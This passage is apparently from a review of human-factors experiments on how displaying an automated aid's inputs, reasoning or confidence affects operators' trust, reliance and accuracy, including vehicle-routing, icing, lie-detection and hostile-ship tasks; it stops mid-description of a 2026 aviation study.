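This is also a better test of input transparency than the experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, because both displays showed the Recommender's scores and verdicts. In that experiment, the basic display left them out. Here the fuller display added only the Recommender's factors, adjustments and starting scores, along with the green borders, which repeated verdicts already on the screen, so most of what it added was inputs and working.

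Participants had to choose a vehicle and state whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The researchers counted a hit only when a participant accepted correct advice and judged the information correctly. This is stricter than the usual hit rate, because someone who sent the right vehicle without noticing a harmless miscalculation did not score a hit.

The fuller display raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94 and reduced the time participants took to make correct decisions from 18.0 seconds to 13.5. Participants also rated their workload lower with it, but they did not trust the Recommender more. With the snow forecasts, by contrast, the data raised trust without improving decisions.

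The benefit depended on reliability. With the less detailed display, participants had a much lower hit rate when the Recommender was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable. With the fuller display, reliability made no significant difference. To check whether the 65%-reliable version had simply produced harder missions by making more errors, the researchers analysed only the 90 missions that were the same at both reliability levels. They found the same effects.

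Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protected people from disuse of a less reliable aid. That is probably partly right, but under their strict definition of a hit, a participant could fail to score one in two ways. They might have rejected correct advice, which is disuse, or accepted it but misjudged whether the information was accurate, which is a failure to understand the aid but does no harm to the mission. The combined hit rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing each failure.

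The results for wrong advice were less encouraging, as the fuller display did not significantly change how much of it people rejected overall. With the fuller display, participants who had the 65%-reliable Recommender rejected 76% of its wrong advice, and those who had the 90%-reliable one rejected 65%. With the less detailed display, reliability made no significant difference, and participants who had the 90%-reliable Recommender rejected 67%.

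With the more reliable aid, people who could see its working caught about as many errors as people who couldn't. But the fall from 76% to 65% is weaker evidence than it looks. The reported p-value of .02 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .04. The effect of reliability also did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = .12).

The more reliable aid almost certainly led to fewer bad decisions, even though participants rejected a smaller share of its wrong advice. Over 120 missions, the 65%-reliable Recommender gave inaccurate information on 42 and the 90%-reliable one on 12. If all of that had produced wrong advice, participants with the fuller display would have accepted wrong advice about 10 times from the less reliable aid (24% of 42) and about 4 times from the more reliable one (35% of 12). The true numbers are smaller because some of the inaccuracies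 were harmless.

### Does transparency matter more when a system is unreliable?

Short predicted that transparency would weaken the effect of reliability on trust and dependence, and credited Gegoff and colleagues with finding this for trust. But their paper reports this interaction for the hit rate, not for trust. The interaction Short later found for final trust in the second snow experiment is therefore a new result.

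Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether transparency and reliability interact. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass had 32 people supervise a swarm of drones that recommended which possible targets to collect. When the recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the correct ones but rejected fewer of the wrong ones. The same researchers also varied transparency in another swarm experiment in 2020. According to Gegoff and colleagues, transparency improved both trust and how accurately people used the advice, about equally whether the swarm was 70% or 90% reliable.

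In that second swarm experiment, trust based on the swarm's reliability was correlated with fewer correct rejections, while trust based on its transparency was correlated with more. These are correlations among 32 people, but they fit the idea that people who trust a system because they can see its reasons stay more alert to its mistakes than people who trust it because of its record.

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that reliability mattered more than transparency. Participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers with a small robot that sometimes misinterpreted events and acted wrongly. The robot always gave some explanation of its actions, and on some runs it also showed its underlying logic. After seeing it make a mistake, people rated its reliability lower even if it made no others, and they remained less sure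 of their ratings. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) adds that more transparency raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

In that experiment, participants' job was to observe the team and evaluate the robot while looking out for targets. Their ratings show how people judge a robot after an error, but can't show whether seeing its logic would have helped them stop one.

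*On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability* (Kaltenbach and Dolgov, 2017) reports an interaction in the opposite direction to Short's. Participants in a simulated coffee factory saw either one line or several lines of information about what the system was doing. Poor reliability (65% rather than 95%) lowered trust when they saw several lines but not when they saw one. Kaltenbach and Dolgov suggest that people who saw only one line knew too little of the system's history for its errors to lower their trust, and could correct those errors easily. The effect appeared only on the positively worded items of a trust questionnaire, so it may not be robust.

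Transparency can lower trust in an unreliable system by making its failures more visible, or raise trust by giving people a way to work around those failures. In the coffee factory, the display may have mostly lowered trust by exposing failures. In the second snow experiment, students could in principle use the data to overrule a bad forecast. They reported more trust in the 70%-reliable service that displayed the data, but followed fewer of its forecasts. They may have been rating the data and the forecast together. The vehicle task is better evidence of whether people catch errors than any of the trust ratings.

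### Why people stop checking

Catching a calculation error takes effort because an operator has to read the inputs and compare them with the advice. Gegoff and colleagues draw on theories in which people pay more attention to information the more valuable they expect it to be and the less effort it takes to get. On this view, it is reasonable to check a system less once it has proved reliable.

A simple version of the trade-off shows why. Let r be the system's reliability, s the chance that a check will catch an error if there is one, L the loss from accepting wrong advice and k the cost of checking. Checking is worth the effort when

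(1 − r) × s × L > k

As an invented example, suppose accepting wrong advice wastes 60 seconds, and a check takes 6 seconds and catches three in four errors. If the system is right 65% of the time, each check saves an average of 0.35 × 0.75 × 60 = 15.75 seconds. If it is right 90% of the time, each check saves only 4.5 seconds, less than the 6 seconds the check takes. An operator who wants to save time should stop checking once the system is right more than about 87% of the time.

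A clearer display makes checking quicker and more likely to succeed, so people should keep checking more reliable systems than they would with a less clear one. But if a system's errors all come from noise, s is close to zero, and reading its inputs to find mistakes is a waste of time however reliable the system is.

The theory also implies that people should check more when mistakes have worse consequences. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by labelling some missions as high risk and deducting more from students' bonuses for errors on those missions. Students did not ask for the fuller display more often on high-risk missions, but the stakes were small, since the bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars. An earlier experiment with a similar task did find that higher risk led people to verify more and reject more wrong advice.

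The decision to check depends on how reliable people believe the system is, and they can be wrong about that. In the snow experiments, students with 90%-reliable services estimated on average that the forecasts were wrong 16% or 18% of the time. At an error rate of 17%, checking in the example above would seem to save about 7.7 seconds.

These students also scored significantly below the 90% accuracy they could have reached by following every forecast. Short cites several earlier experiments in which people did worse than a highly reliable aid would have done alone. People who work with a good system can therefore both miss its rare errors and overrule it when it is right.

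It is also unclear whether the participants in the vehicle task checked less. They decided fastest when the Recommender was 90% reliable and the display was fuller, which suggests they did. But Gegoff and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their data whether people didn't read the extra information or read it and failed to understand it. They recommend tracking participants' eye movements, or hiding parts of the display until participants ask for them.

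Once people stop checking, they may lose the evidence that would make them start again. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which each user can do a task alone, accept an AI system's answer unchecked, or check it. Users learn how good the answer really was only if they check. Otherwise, they get a vaguer impression that tends to be too favourable. The simulation assumes this and so cannot confirm it, but it is plausible for many jobs. Participants in the snow and vehicle experiments had an advantage because they learned after every decision whether the advice had been right, even if they hadn't checked it.

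## When does reporting reliability or confidence help?

Checking a system's inputs each time takes effort, and when the system is good, operators spend most of that time checking advice that was right. If the system accurately reported how reliable its advice was, operators would know which checks to skip. Some operators also can't interpret the inputs well. A pilot would struggle to diagnose ice from the raw performance measurements that an icing aid processes, but can quickly understand "low confidence".

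The rescue drone could report its reliability as an overall figure ("right on 85% of flights"), as its confidence in a single choice ("55% on this flight"), or as a statement of its weaknesses ("unreliable when two beacons are almost equally far away"). Unlike the overall figure, the other two can help an operator decide which choices to overrule. But the statement of weaknesses helps only if the operator can see how far away the beacons are, so this form of output transparency requires some input transparency.

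### Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change

In McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw a graph showing whether its current confidence was high, variable or low.

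The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A pilot who has mistaken tail ice for wing ice can still recover by switching to the other response. A low rating may have kept pilots from committing too firmly to the aid's diagnosis.

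This experiment provides some of the best evidence for output transparency because the participants were experienced pilots and it measured stalls, which are more serious than low scores on a trust questionnaire. However, each group had only 15 pilots. The results favour case-by-case confidence over an overall figure, but because both groups received output information, they can't show how either compares with a display of inputs.

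Some pilots went further and rejected all low-confidence advice. This was a good rule for a pilot with no better way to judge the advice, because only 25% of it was right, compared with 89% of the high-confidence advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* calls the practice a problem, because some of the rejected advice was right.

### What makes a rating worth having

Ratings helped these pilots but did little for the students in the ship and vehicle tasks, probably in large part because of the numbers the ratings represented.

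Two hypothetical aids each give advice on 100 cases, with two possible actions in each case. Both report high confidence in half of the cases and are right in 90% of those. In the low-confidence cases, aid A is right 60% of the time, like the aid in the vehicle task, and aid B is right 25% of the time, like the icing aid. The operator follows all the high-confidence advice. The table shows how many of the 100 decisions will be correct, depending on what the operator does in the other 50 cases.

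| What the operator does when confidence is low | Aid A (low-confidence advice right 60%) | Aid B (low-confidence advice right 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | 75 | 57.5 |
| Does the opposite | 65 | 82.5 |
| Decides alone and is right 55% of the time | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Decides alone and is right 70% of the time | 80 | 80 |

Both aids' confidence ratings are perfectly accurate. But aid A's ratings don't help an operator who is right 55% of the time alone, because that operator should follow all of its advice with or without them. With aid B, the same operator can go from 57.5 correct decisions to 82.5 by doing the opposite of what the aid advises whenever its confidence is low.

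A reliability rating is useful only if it varies enough to change the best decision. If someone's only alternative is right 55% of the time, a drop in the system's reliability from 62% to 50% matters more than a drop from 90% to 60%, because only the first drop makes the alternative the better choice.

The operator also needs a better alternative when confidence is low. If there are only two possible actions and the advice is very bad, the operator can take the other action. This doesn't work when there are more options. If the drone gives its choice among four beacons a 25% chance of being right, the other three share the remaining 75%. An operator who can't tell those three apart has a 25% chance with any of them, and so gains nothing by overruling the drone. The same rating becomes useful if the operator has a camera view or a map to help tell them apart.

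Both conditions fit in one formula. Let wᵢ be the share of cases that get rating i, pᵢ the chance that advice with that rating is right, and qᵢ the chance that the operator's best alternative is right. The most that the ratings can add to the share of correct decisions is

V = Σ wᵢ max(pᵢ, qᵢ) − max(Σ wᵢpᵢ, Σ wᵢqᵢ)

V is zero if the advice beats the alternative at every rating, or if the alternative beats the advice at every rating. (This treats the operator as either following the advice or not. Someone who weighs each piece of advice against their own impression of the case can gain a little more, as in the calculation for the vehicle task.)

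The formula also assumes that the ratings are accurate, meaning that advice rated at 90% is right nine times in ten. But accuracy alone doesn't make ratings very useful. If an aid is right 80% of the time and rates every piece of advice at 80%, its ratings are perfectly accurate but give the user no more information than the overall figure.

### Alarms with more than two levels

An ordinary alarm has two states, such as "OK" and "too high". A likelihood alarm adds at least one level between them, such as "potentially too high", which gives a rough confidence rating. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people did better with likelihood alarms than with two-state alarms. The extra level may have helped because participants had to do a second, unaided task at the same time.

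Reporting how likely an alarm is to be real can help an operator who lacks the time to check every alarm. In a hypothetical control room, an alarm goes off 100 times in a shift, and 40 of the alarms are real. An operator with time to check them all will find all 40 problems, however many levels the alarm has. If a second task leaves time for only 30 checks, an operator with a two-state alarm can only pick 30 at random, and will find about 12 problems. But if the alarm reports "too high" 30 times, of which 27 are real, and "potentially too high" 70 times, of which 13 are real, the operator can check the 30 "too high" alarms and find 27 problems.

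Here the operator uses the rating to decide where to look, then checks whether the alarm was right. This task suits confidence ratings better than the vehicle task did, where students had one mission at a time and more than enough time to study it.

The wider evidence on graded alarms is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, cite several studies in which graded information helped, including one from 1988 with a four-level alarm and one from 2002 with an aid that ranked possible target locations on five levels. They also cite two studies that did not find a benefit. One is a second 2014 study by Wiczorek, Manzey and a colleague, which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* counts as a success. A benefit is plausible for busy operators, but it is unlikely to be large and dependable if reviewers can't agree on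 which studies found it.

### An aid that is nearly always right

Bartlett and McCarley's experiments are the clearest null results. Participants decided whether images of 256 by 256 random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, which was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. An aid that was right 93% of the time also gave its answer. In two of the 2017 experiments, it added an estimate of how strong the evidence was, and in the other it gave only "blue" or "orange". Participants performed similarly with and without the estimate, although this compares separate experiments.

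*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019) tested other ways for the same aid to express the strength of its evidence: a raw value, a likelihood ratio (such as 39 to 1), a confidence rating, a verbal statement, and words combined with a visual scale. None did noticeably better than the others.

An ideal user had little to gain from seeing the aid's full evidence instead of just its plain answers. Suppose someone judges the dots correctly 75% of the time alone (an invented figure) and makes mistakes unrelated to the aid's. In the standard signal-detection model, the best possible use of the plain answers could raise this person's accuracy to about 93.3%. The best possible use of the full evidence could raise it to about 94.8%, which is at most 1.5 percentage points higher.

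Real participants fell well short of the ideal, however. In the 2017 experiments, their performance was closest to the two least efficient of seven models of how a person might combine two opinions. One very inefficient method is to flip a coin whenever the person and the aid disagree. Someone who is right 75% of the time would then score

(0.75 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.84

which is nine points worse than copying the aid. People like this have plenty to gain from a display that persuades them to defer. One might expect "39 to 1", which amounts to a confidence of 97.5%, to do that. The results suggest that changing the format won't fix the way people combine their own judgement with a machine's, at least in a task where they can't see why they and the machine disagree.

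### Confidence scores and explanations

Research on machine-learning models, which derive their rules from data, considerably strengthened the argument for output transparency. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested adding a confidence score to each of a model's predictions, and adding an explanation of how much each feature of the case had contributed to the prediction. The confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but the explanations did not, which goes against the argument for input transparency.

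This result isn't a direct refutation, because an explanation of this kind gives the weight of each feature, which is closer to the system's rule than to its raw inputs, and people may already see the inputs. But anyone who expects reasons to help more than ratings in general has to account for it.

In a later experiment, *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) separated the forms of output information more finely. They asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of the person's details, such as age, education, type of job and weekly hours. The AI system used the same details as its inputs, so input transparency was equal across groups and the experiment measures what output information adds to it. One group worked without AI. The others saw the predictions of a model that was right 80% of the time, with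 different information about how good it was.

| Information about the AI | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and "correct 80% of the time" | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Participants could have scored 80% by copying the AI. Only the two groups whose information changed from case to case did better than that, and only those two significantly outperformed the people who had no AI. Giving participants only the AI's overall accuracy of 80% did little, so Behzad and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that any information about the AI's performance improved results. However, judging by the published standard errors, the confidence group's 2.9-point lead over the group given the overall figure could be due to chance.

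The task met the conditions for useful ratings fairly well. People were right 78% of the time alone, so they had a decent alternative when the AI was unsure. (They were probably worse than that on the cases the AI found hard.)

The experiment is most informative about accuracy because the researchers deliberately made some of the confidence ratings misleading. The AI was wrong about 8 of the 40 people. Its confidence was below 80% for four of them, which was a fair warning, and above 80% for the other four. The figures below compare the odds of following the AI in the confidence group with the odds among people who saw only the prediction. The odds are the chance of following the AI divided by the chance of not following it.

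| AI's prediction | Change in the odds of following it |
|---|---|
| Correct | About doubled |
| Wrong, with low confidence | Fell by about 40% |
| Wrong, with high confidence | Nearly tripled |

People therefore used the ratings sensibly, but this hurt their decisions when the ratings were misleading. Across all eight errors, they followed about as much wrong advice as people who had no ratings. Their higher scores came mainly from accepting more correct predictions. This result depends on the even split between fair and misleading ratings, which the researchers chose. An AI system that was rarely confident when wrong would have helped people more, while one that was usually confident when wrong could have left them worse off than having no ratings.

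### Telling people where a system is weak

The last group in that experiment was meant to learn about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. To find them, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be wrong. The tree used a series of simple questions to sort similar people into groups, so the researchers could calculate how often the AI was right about each group.

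The researchers considered showing participants the whole 517-node tree, or the path of questions that led to each person, but decided that this would be overwhelming. Participants instead saw a line such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%", with no explanation of what made those individuals similar. This is a confidence rating calculated in another way, so it is unsurprising that the results for this group and the confidence group did not differ significantly, although the paper credits the strength-and-weakness information with slightly better trust calibration. Participants in this group also did not rate their understanding of the AI any higher.

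The tree was also only 66% accurate at telling the model's correct predictions from its mistakes. Finding where a system is weak can itself be hard, and it will be hardest for systems whose errors follow no simple pattern.

When a system's errors follow a simple pattern, describing the pattern in words could help more than giving a percentage. In the snow experiments, all the misleading forecasts fell between four and seven inches. Students could have read "Be careful with forecasts between four and seven inches" in a few seconds and applied it to every forecast without any new display. They would also have known why a forecast was doubtful, which they can't learn from a rating of 60%. None of the experiments described here tested a statement like that, so it is a guess that it would help more than a good confidence rating.

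### Why people resist a confident accusation

People may not act on a system's judgment even when it reports high confidence. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people to judge whether written statements about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines at work were true. A fictitious AI rated each statement from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and people answered on the same scale. Some learned that the AI was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate. The main analysis covered 373 people, who each judged ten statements.

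Participants stayed closer to the more accurate AI, so the overall accuracy figure had some effect. But when the AI judged a statement to be a lie, participants' answers were on average 19 points more trusting than its verdict, and the gap grew as the AI became more confident. When it judged a statement true, their answers were only about 5 points less trusting. Loconte and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the 89%-accurate AI more closely when it was confident. They concluded that people instead tended to reject confident verdicts, especially accusations.

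The scale could have produced much of this pattern. Someone who is inclined to believe people might ignore the AI and answer +25 every time. That answer is 20 points from a verdict of either +5 or +45, but 30 points from a weak accusation of −5 and 70 points from a strong one of −45. This person would seem to resist confident accusations in particular, despite having ignored the AI. The real participants paid some attention to the AI, but partial attention combined with a trusting nature would give similar results. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier research that people tend to assume others are honest.

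The confidence ratings were also uninformative because the experimenters assigned them at random. A "very confident" verdict was no more likely to be right than an "indecisive" one. Participants therefore lost nothing by ignoring the ratings, but they did worse by giving too little weight to the overall accuracy.

To measure this loss, the researchers calculated how often a true statement would get a more trusting score than a lie if one of each were picked at random. Guessing gives 0.50. The 89%-accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, and the people it advised scored 0.76. The 54%-accurate AI scored 0.54 alone, and the people it advised scored 0.57, which is not a significant difference.

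These results weaken the case for input transparency. Everyone could read the full statement, which was all the information a real system of this kind would have had. This didn't enable them to spot the AI's mistakes, because people tell lies from truth with about chance accuracy, according to earlier research. Many participants thought they were better at it than that, and those who thought they could outperform the AI moved further from its verdicts. In a task like this, telling people that the AI is right 89% of the time helps them more than any amount of raw data, if they believe it.

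Whether someone should act on a confident accusation also depends on what a mistake would cost. If a false accusation does harm F and an undetected lie does harm M, accusing is the better choice only when the chance of a lie is greater than

F / (F + M)

If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as missing a lie, the chance that someone is lying has to be above 90% to justify accusing them. An insurance investigator could then fully trust an AI system's estimate that a claimant is 85% likely to be lying and still be right not to accuse them. The same estimate would be ample reason to ask the claimant for a receipt. Participants in the experiment had no such stakes, since they were neither paid for accuracy nor told what would happen to the people they judged.

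## Does transparency lead to calibrated trust and better reliance?

In the lie-detection experiment, people who knew that an AI was right 89% of the time still gave its verdicts too little weight. Designers often hope that transparency will solve this sort of problem by helping people understand a system, so that they trust it as much as it deserves and rely on it when it is likely to be right. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), a study of automated driving, describes part of this process as a loop in which drivers' perception of how well the automation performs affects their trust, and their trust affects how they use it. A driver who trusts the car will probably leave the automation on and watch the road less.

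Transparency does not guarantee calibrated trust or better reliance. A display may not improve understanding, people who understand a system may still trust it too much, and people who trust it may still prefer to do the task themselves.

### What the pooled experiments show

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis of transparency. Short reports these effect sizes from it:

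| Effect of transparency on | Overall | Routine work | When automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Figures like these normally give the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. If these do, the average person with a more transparent system trusted it more than about 79% of people with a less transparent system trusted theirs. The overall effect on errors is larger.

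When automation failed, transparency reduced errors less than half as much as it did in routine work. This fits the vehicle experiments, where the fuller display mainly helped people accept correct advice. But transparency raised dependence most when automation failed, which is odd because following a failing aid more often should lead to more errors. Perhaps some experiments measured dependence and others measured errors, or some counted going back to the automation after a failure as dependence.

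The figure for errors during failures may also be based on very little data. If the overall effect on errors is a weighted average of the other two, failures contributed only about 5% of the weight.

Nor do these figures show whether inputs or outputs help more. Short gives one set of figures for all forms of transparency combined.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) looked at the experiments one by one and were more cautious. Their review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, included 17 experiments on safety-critical work, about half of them military. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, the reviewers saw a trend towards better situation awareness and performance with more transparency, without extra workload. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had built the extra information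 into the main display.

Van de Merwe and colleagues also describe two earlier reviews of five experiments each. One found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance. The other found that experimenters disagreed about which information belonged to which level of the US Army's three-level model, so a display considered more transparent in one experiment might not have counted as more transparent in another.

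A second meta-analysis gives a reason to doubt the large effect on errors. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten experiments on automation transparency and could not conclude that it improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, but an average benefit of nearly one standard deviation would normally be easy to detect in ten experiments, unless their results differed widely.

### Higher trust and calibrated trust

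Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do, so an increase in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time. If an operator thinks it is right 60% of the time, a display that raises this estimate by ten percentage points corrects it. If the operator already thinks the aid is right 80% of the time, the same display doubles the overestimate.

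Trust questionnaires rarely show which of these has happened, because nobody knows what percentage a rating of 5 out of 7 stands for. A better test compares people's trust in a good and a bad version of the same system. If transparency calibrates trust, the gap between the two ratings should widen when the system is more transparent.

Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study gave the 90%-reliable Recommender an average trust rating of 3.14 and the 65%-reliable one 2.30. The gap was 1.07 standard deviations with the less detailed display and 1.27 with the fuller one, a difference well within chance. Trust followed reliability, but the fuller display didn't noticeably make it do so more closely. Much of the difference in trust may have come from the instructions, which told participants roughly how reliable their version was.

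Judged by the gap in trust between reliable and unreliable systems, transparency made trust better calibrated in one other experiment and worse calibrated in two. In Kaltenbach and Dolgov's coffee factory, more information widened the gap. In Short's second snow experiment, the weather data narrowed it by raising trust mostly in the worse service. Short also mentions an unpublished experiment in which transparency weakened the effect of reliability on both trust and dependence.

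This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) that transparency clearly helps people calibrate their trust. The paper cites the 2023 meta-analysis among other work, but an average rise in trust, even a large one, is not evidence of calibration.

Trust can also fail to adjust when a system's reliability changes. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which automation became more or less reliable between blocks of trials, and participants received immediate feedback on their own performance. Their trust depended on the automation's initial reliability, then declined in both groups instead of following the changes in reliability. Their performance did follow those changes, as one would expect if they kept using the automation regardless of how much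 they trusted it.

### From trust to dependence

Researchers have often treated dependence as a measure of trust. Many write as if the two were perfectly correlated, according to Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*.

Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it was "quite low". In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, trust ratings rose with reliability about twice as fast as dependence did. A designer who judges an improvement by a trust questionnaire is therefore likely to overestimate how much it will change what people do.

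One reason for the weak correlation between trust and reliance is that people also consider how well they could do the task themselves. An operator who rates their trust in an aid at 8 out of 10 and their confidence in themselves at 9 has less reason to use it than an operator who gives ratings of 5 and 3, despite trusting it more. Patton tested this idea with two tasks, managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships. In both, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more.

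Hard tasks can also weaken the link between trust and dependence. People who are struggling may follow an aid even when they could do better alone. *Transparent systems, opaque results* recounts how Wickens and a colleague compared this to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". Short cites a 2025 study in which trust predicted dependence less well when workload was high.

If trust and dependence are only weakly related, transparency probably doesn't change people's behaviour mainly by changing their trust. Suppose that it worked only in this way. In a simple linear model, with both effects in standard deviations,

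effect on dependence = effect on trust × correlation between trust and dependence

The meta-analysis gives 0.45 for dependence and 0.81 for trust. If transparency affected dependence only through trust, the correlation between the two would have to be about 0.56, which few people would call quite low. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different experiments, and a correlation across people need not equal the effect of changing one person's trust. Still, a display could plausibly affect dependence without changing trust. For example, a student who can see the Recommender's arithmetic may confirm a recommendation in a few seconds without changing their opinion of the Recommender.

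### A hostile ship among six

Patton and colleagues measured trust, dependence and accuracy in one experiment, so the three can be compared directly. They analysed results from 126 participants, who each moved a ship around a screen one step at a time. Six other ships moved whenever the participant's ship did. One of the six was hostile, and was either "hunting" (approaching the participant's ship) or "shadowing" (copying its moves). The other five were patrolling or heading for destinations of their own. Every ship strayed from its plan on about a quarter of its moves, so participants had to watch for several moves to find the one that was responding to them.

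From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship it rated most likely to be hostile. It counted how often each ship had moved in the direction a hunting ship would have taken, and how often in the direction a shadowing ship would have taken. Distance from the participant mattered only because a hunting ship was expected to make the move that brought it closest to them. A distant ship that kept closing in would therefore score highly, while a patrolling ship that passed beside the participant would not score higher for being near.

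Half the participants also saw a line of text explaining the choice, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves. This is more informative than a list of factors because it includes the value the aid calculated from the ship's movements. It also gives some indication of confidence, since 13 out of 15 is stronger evidence than 9 out of 15.

| Measure | No explanation | Explanation |
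|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Advice followed | 86% | 88% |
| Wrong advice followed | 68% | 74% |
| Moves before deciding | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| Correct answers after the aid was gone | 39% | 50% |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. Participants identified the ship and its behaviour correctly on 75% of the trials with the aid, and the explanation did not significantly change this. The last row of the table comes closest to testing whether people learned anything about hostile ships from the explanation, but it is based on two trials per person.

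Participants seem to have read the explanation, at least at first. They spent 2.3 seconds on the move when it appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the previous move. Patton and colleagues suggest that tracking the ships left people too little working memory to use the explanation. They also note that it may have been redundant. Once people had picked the right ship, they named the right behaviour 93% of the time whether or not they had seen an explanation.

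The explanation also gave the count only for the highlighted ship, though the other ships' counts would have been most useful for catching errors. If ship 2 had matched on 13 moves and ship 5 on 12, the aid's choice was close to a guess between the two, but participants saw only the 13.

The count could also be misleading. If a participant moved left several times while a patrolling ship was also moving left by coincidence, the aid could misclassify the patrol as shadowing. The explanation would then correctly show that the ship had made the same moves. The participant could expose the mistake by turning right and seeing whether the ship followed, but the explanation didn't include this suggestion.

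### Agreement and misuse

Participants in the hostile-ship experiment agreed with the aid on 87% of trials, and the aid was right on 87% of trials. The percentages matched because participants rejected correct advice on nearly as many trials as they accepted wrong advice. They agreed with the wrong advice 71% of the time, which implies that they accepted only about 89% of the correct advice. Measuring calibration by comparing the two overall percentages would therefore have made it look perfect.

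The explanation may have increased misuse. Taken at face value, the averages imply that it led people to accept about 1.2 more pieces of correct advice and 0.8 more of wrong advice per 100 trials. Patton and colleagues conclude that transparency had no effect on compliance, but their data are less definite about wrong advice, where the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points less acceptance to 20 points more.

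Decisions can improve overall even when misuse increases. Rejecting correct advice in this task guarantees a wrong choice, but someone who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right ship among the other five. An extra 1.2 correct acceptances would therefore outweigh an extra 0.8 wrong ones. The balance would change if accepting a wrong answer were much more harmful, for example if a navy fired on the ship its officers had identified.

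Experiments on the vehicle task have also found that people are more inclined to agree with the automation when it is more transparent. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency led people to verify the automation less, without making their decisions more accurate. It also removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. The paper counts less checking and faster decisions as benefits, which they are if people can judge the advice just as well from the display. But in the same experiment, people checked more when the risk was high, and they also rejected more wrong advice. A display that makes checking feel unnecessary could be dangerous in a task where the figures the aid shows contain the same mistake as its advice.

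### Telling people to check, and letting them choose

Software could warn people when they trust an aid too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* tested such warnings with uncrewed vehicles.

In the 2025 paper's experiment, some participants received feedback whenever their trust was inappropriate. It told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not improve their accuracy or increase the benefit of a more transparent display. With the more transparent display, people were more accurate, decided faster, trusted the aid more and found the work easier.

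Operators who know they trust an aid too much still don't know which advice to reject, so it is not surprising that the warnings failed. A reminder to be careful helps only people who could already recognise wrong advice but were not trying to. If an aid is right 80% of the time and a warned operator rejects more of its advice at random, four out of five of the extra rejections will be mistakes.

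Another idea is to let operators choose when to see an aid's reasoning, so that they read it only when it is worth the effort. In experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, this choice did not improve students' decisions. But it had little chance to help, because the fuller display did not significantly improve accuracy even when students had no choice about seeing it.

Operators also have to decide whether to look at the reasoning without knowing whether it contains a mistake. A mission may seem too easy to make checking the reasoning worthwhile only because the student has missed the same storm as the Recommender. Giving people this choice works best when they can tell in advance which advice is doubtful, and a confidence rating might help them do that.

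### When transparency adds work

Researchers have long disagreed about whether transparency increases an operator's workload, and *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* cites studies on both sides. It also cites warnings that too much detail can distract people from what matters, and that information they can't interpret or act on can reduce their trust. It proposes modeling an operator's trust and workload, and adjusting how much the system shows as those change.

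*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army study, found a clear drawback to transparency. Twenty-four army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on target and managing fuel tanks. Automation could take over a task when a model of the aviator's workload indicated that they had too much to do. Each aviator worked both with and without displays that showed the automation's state and reasons. In some sessions the automation took over by itself, and in others it suggested doing so and let the aviator decide.

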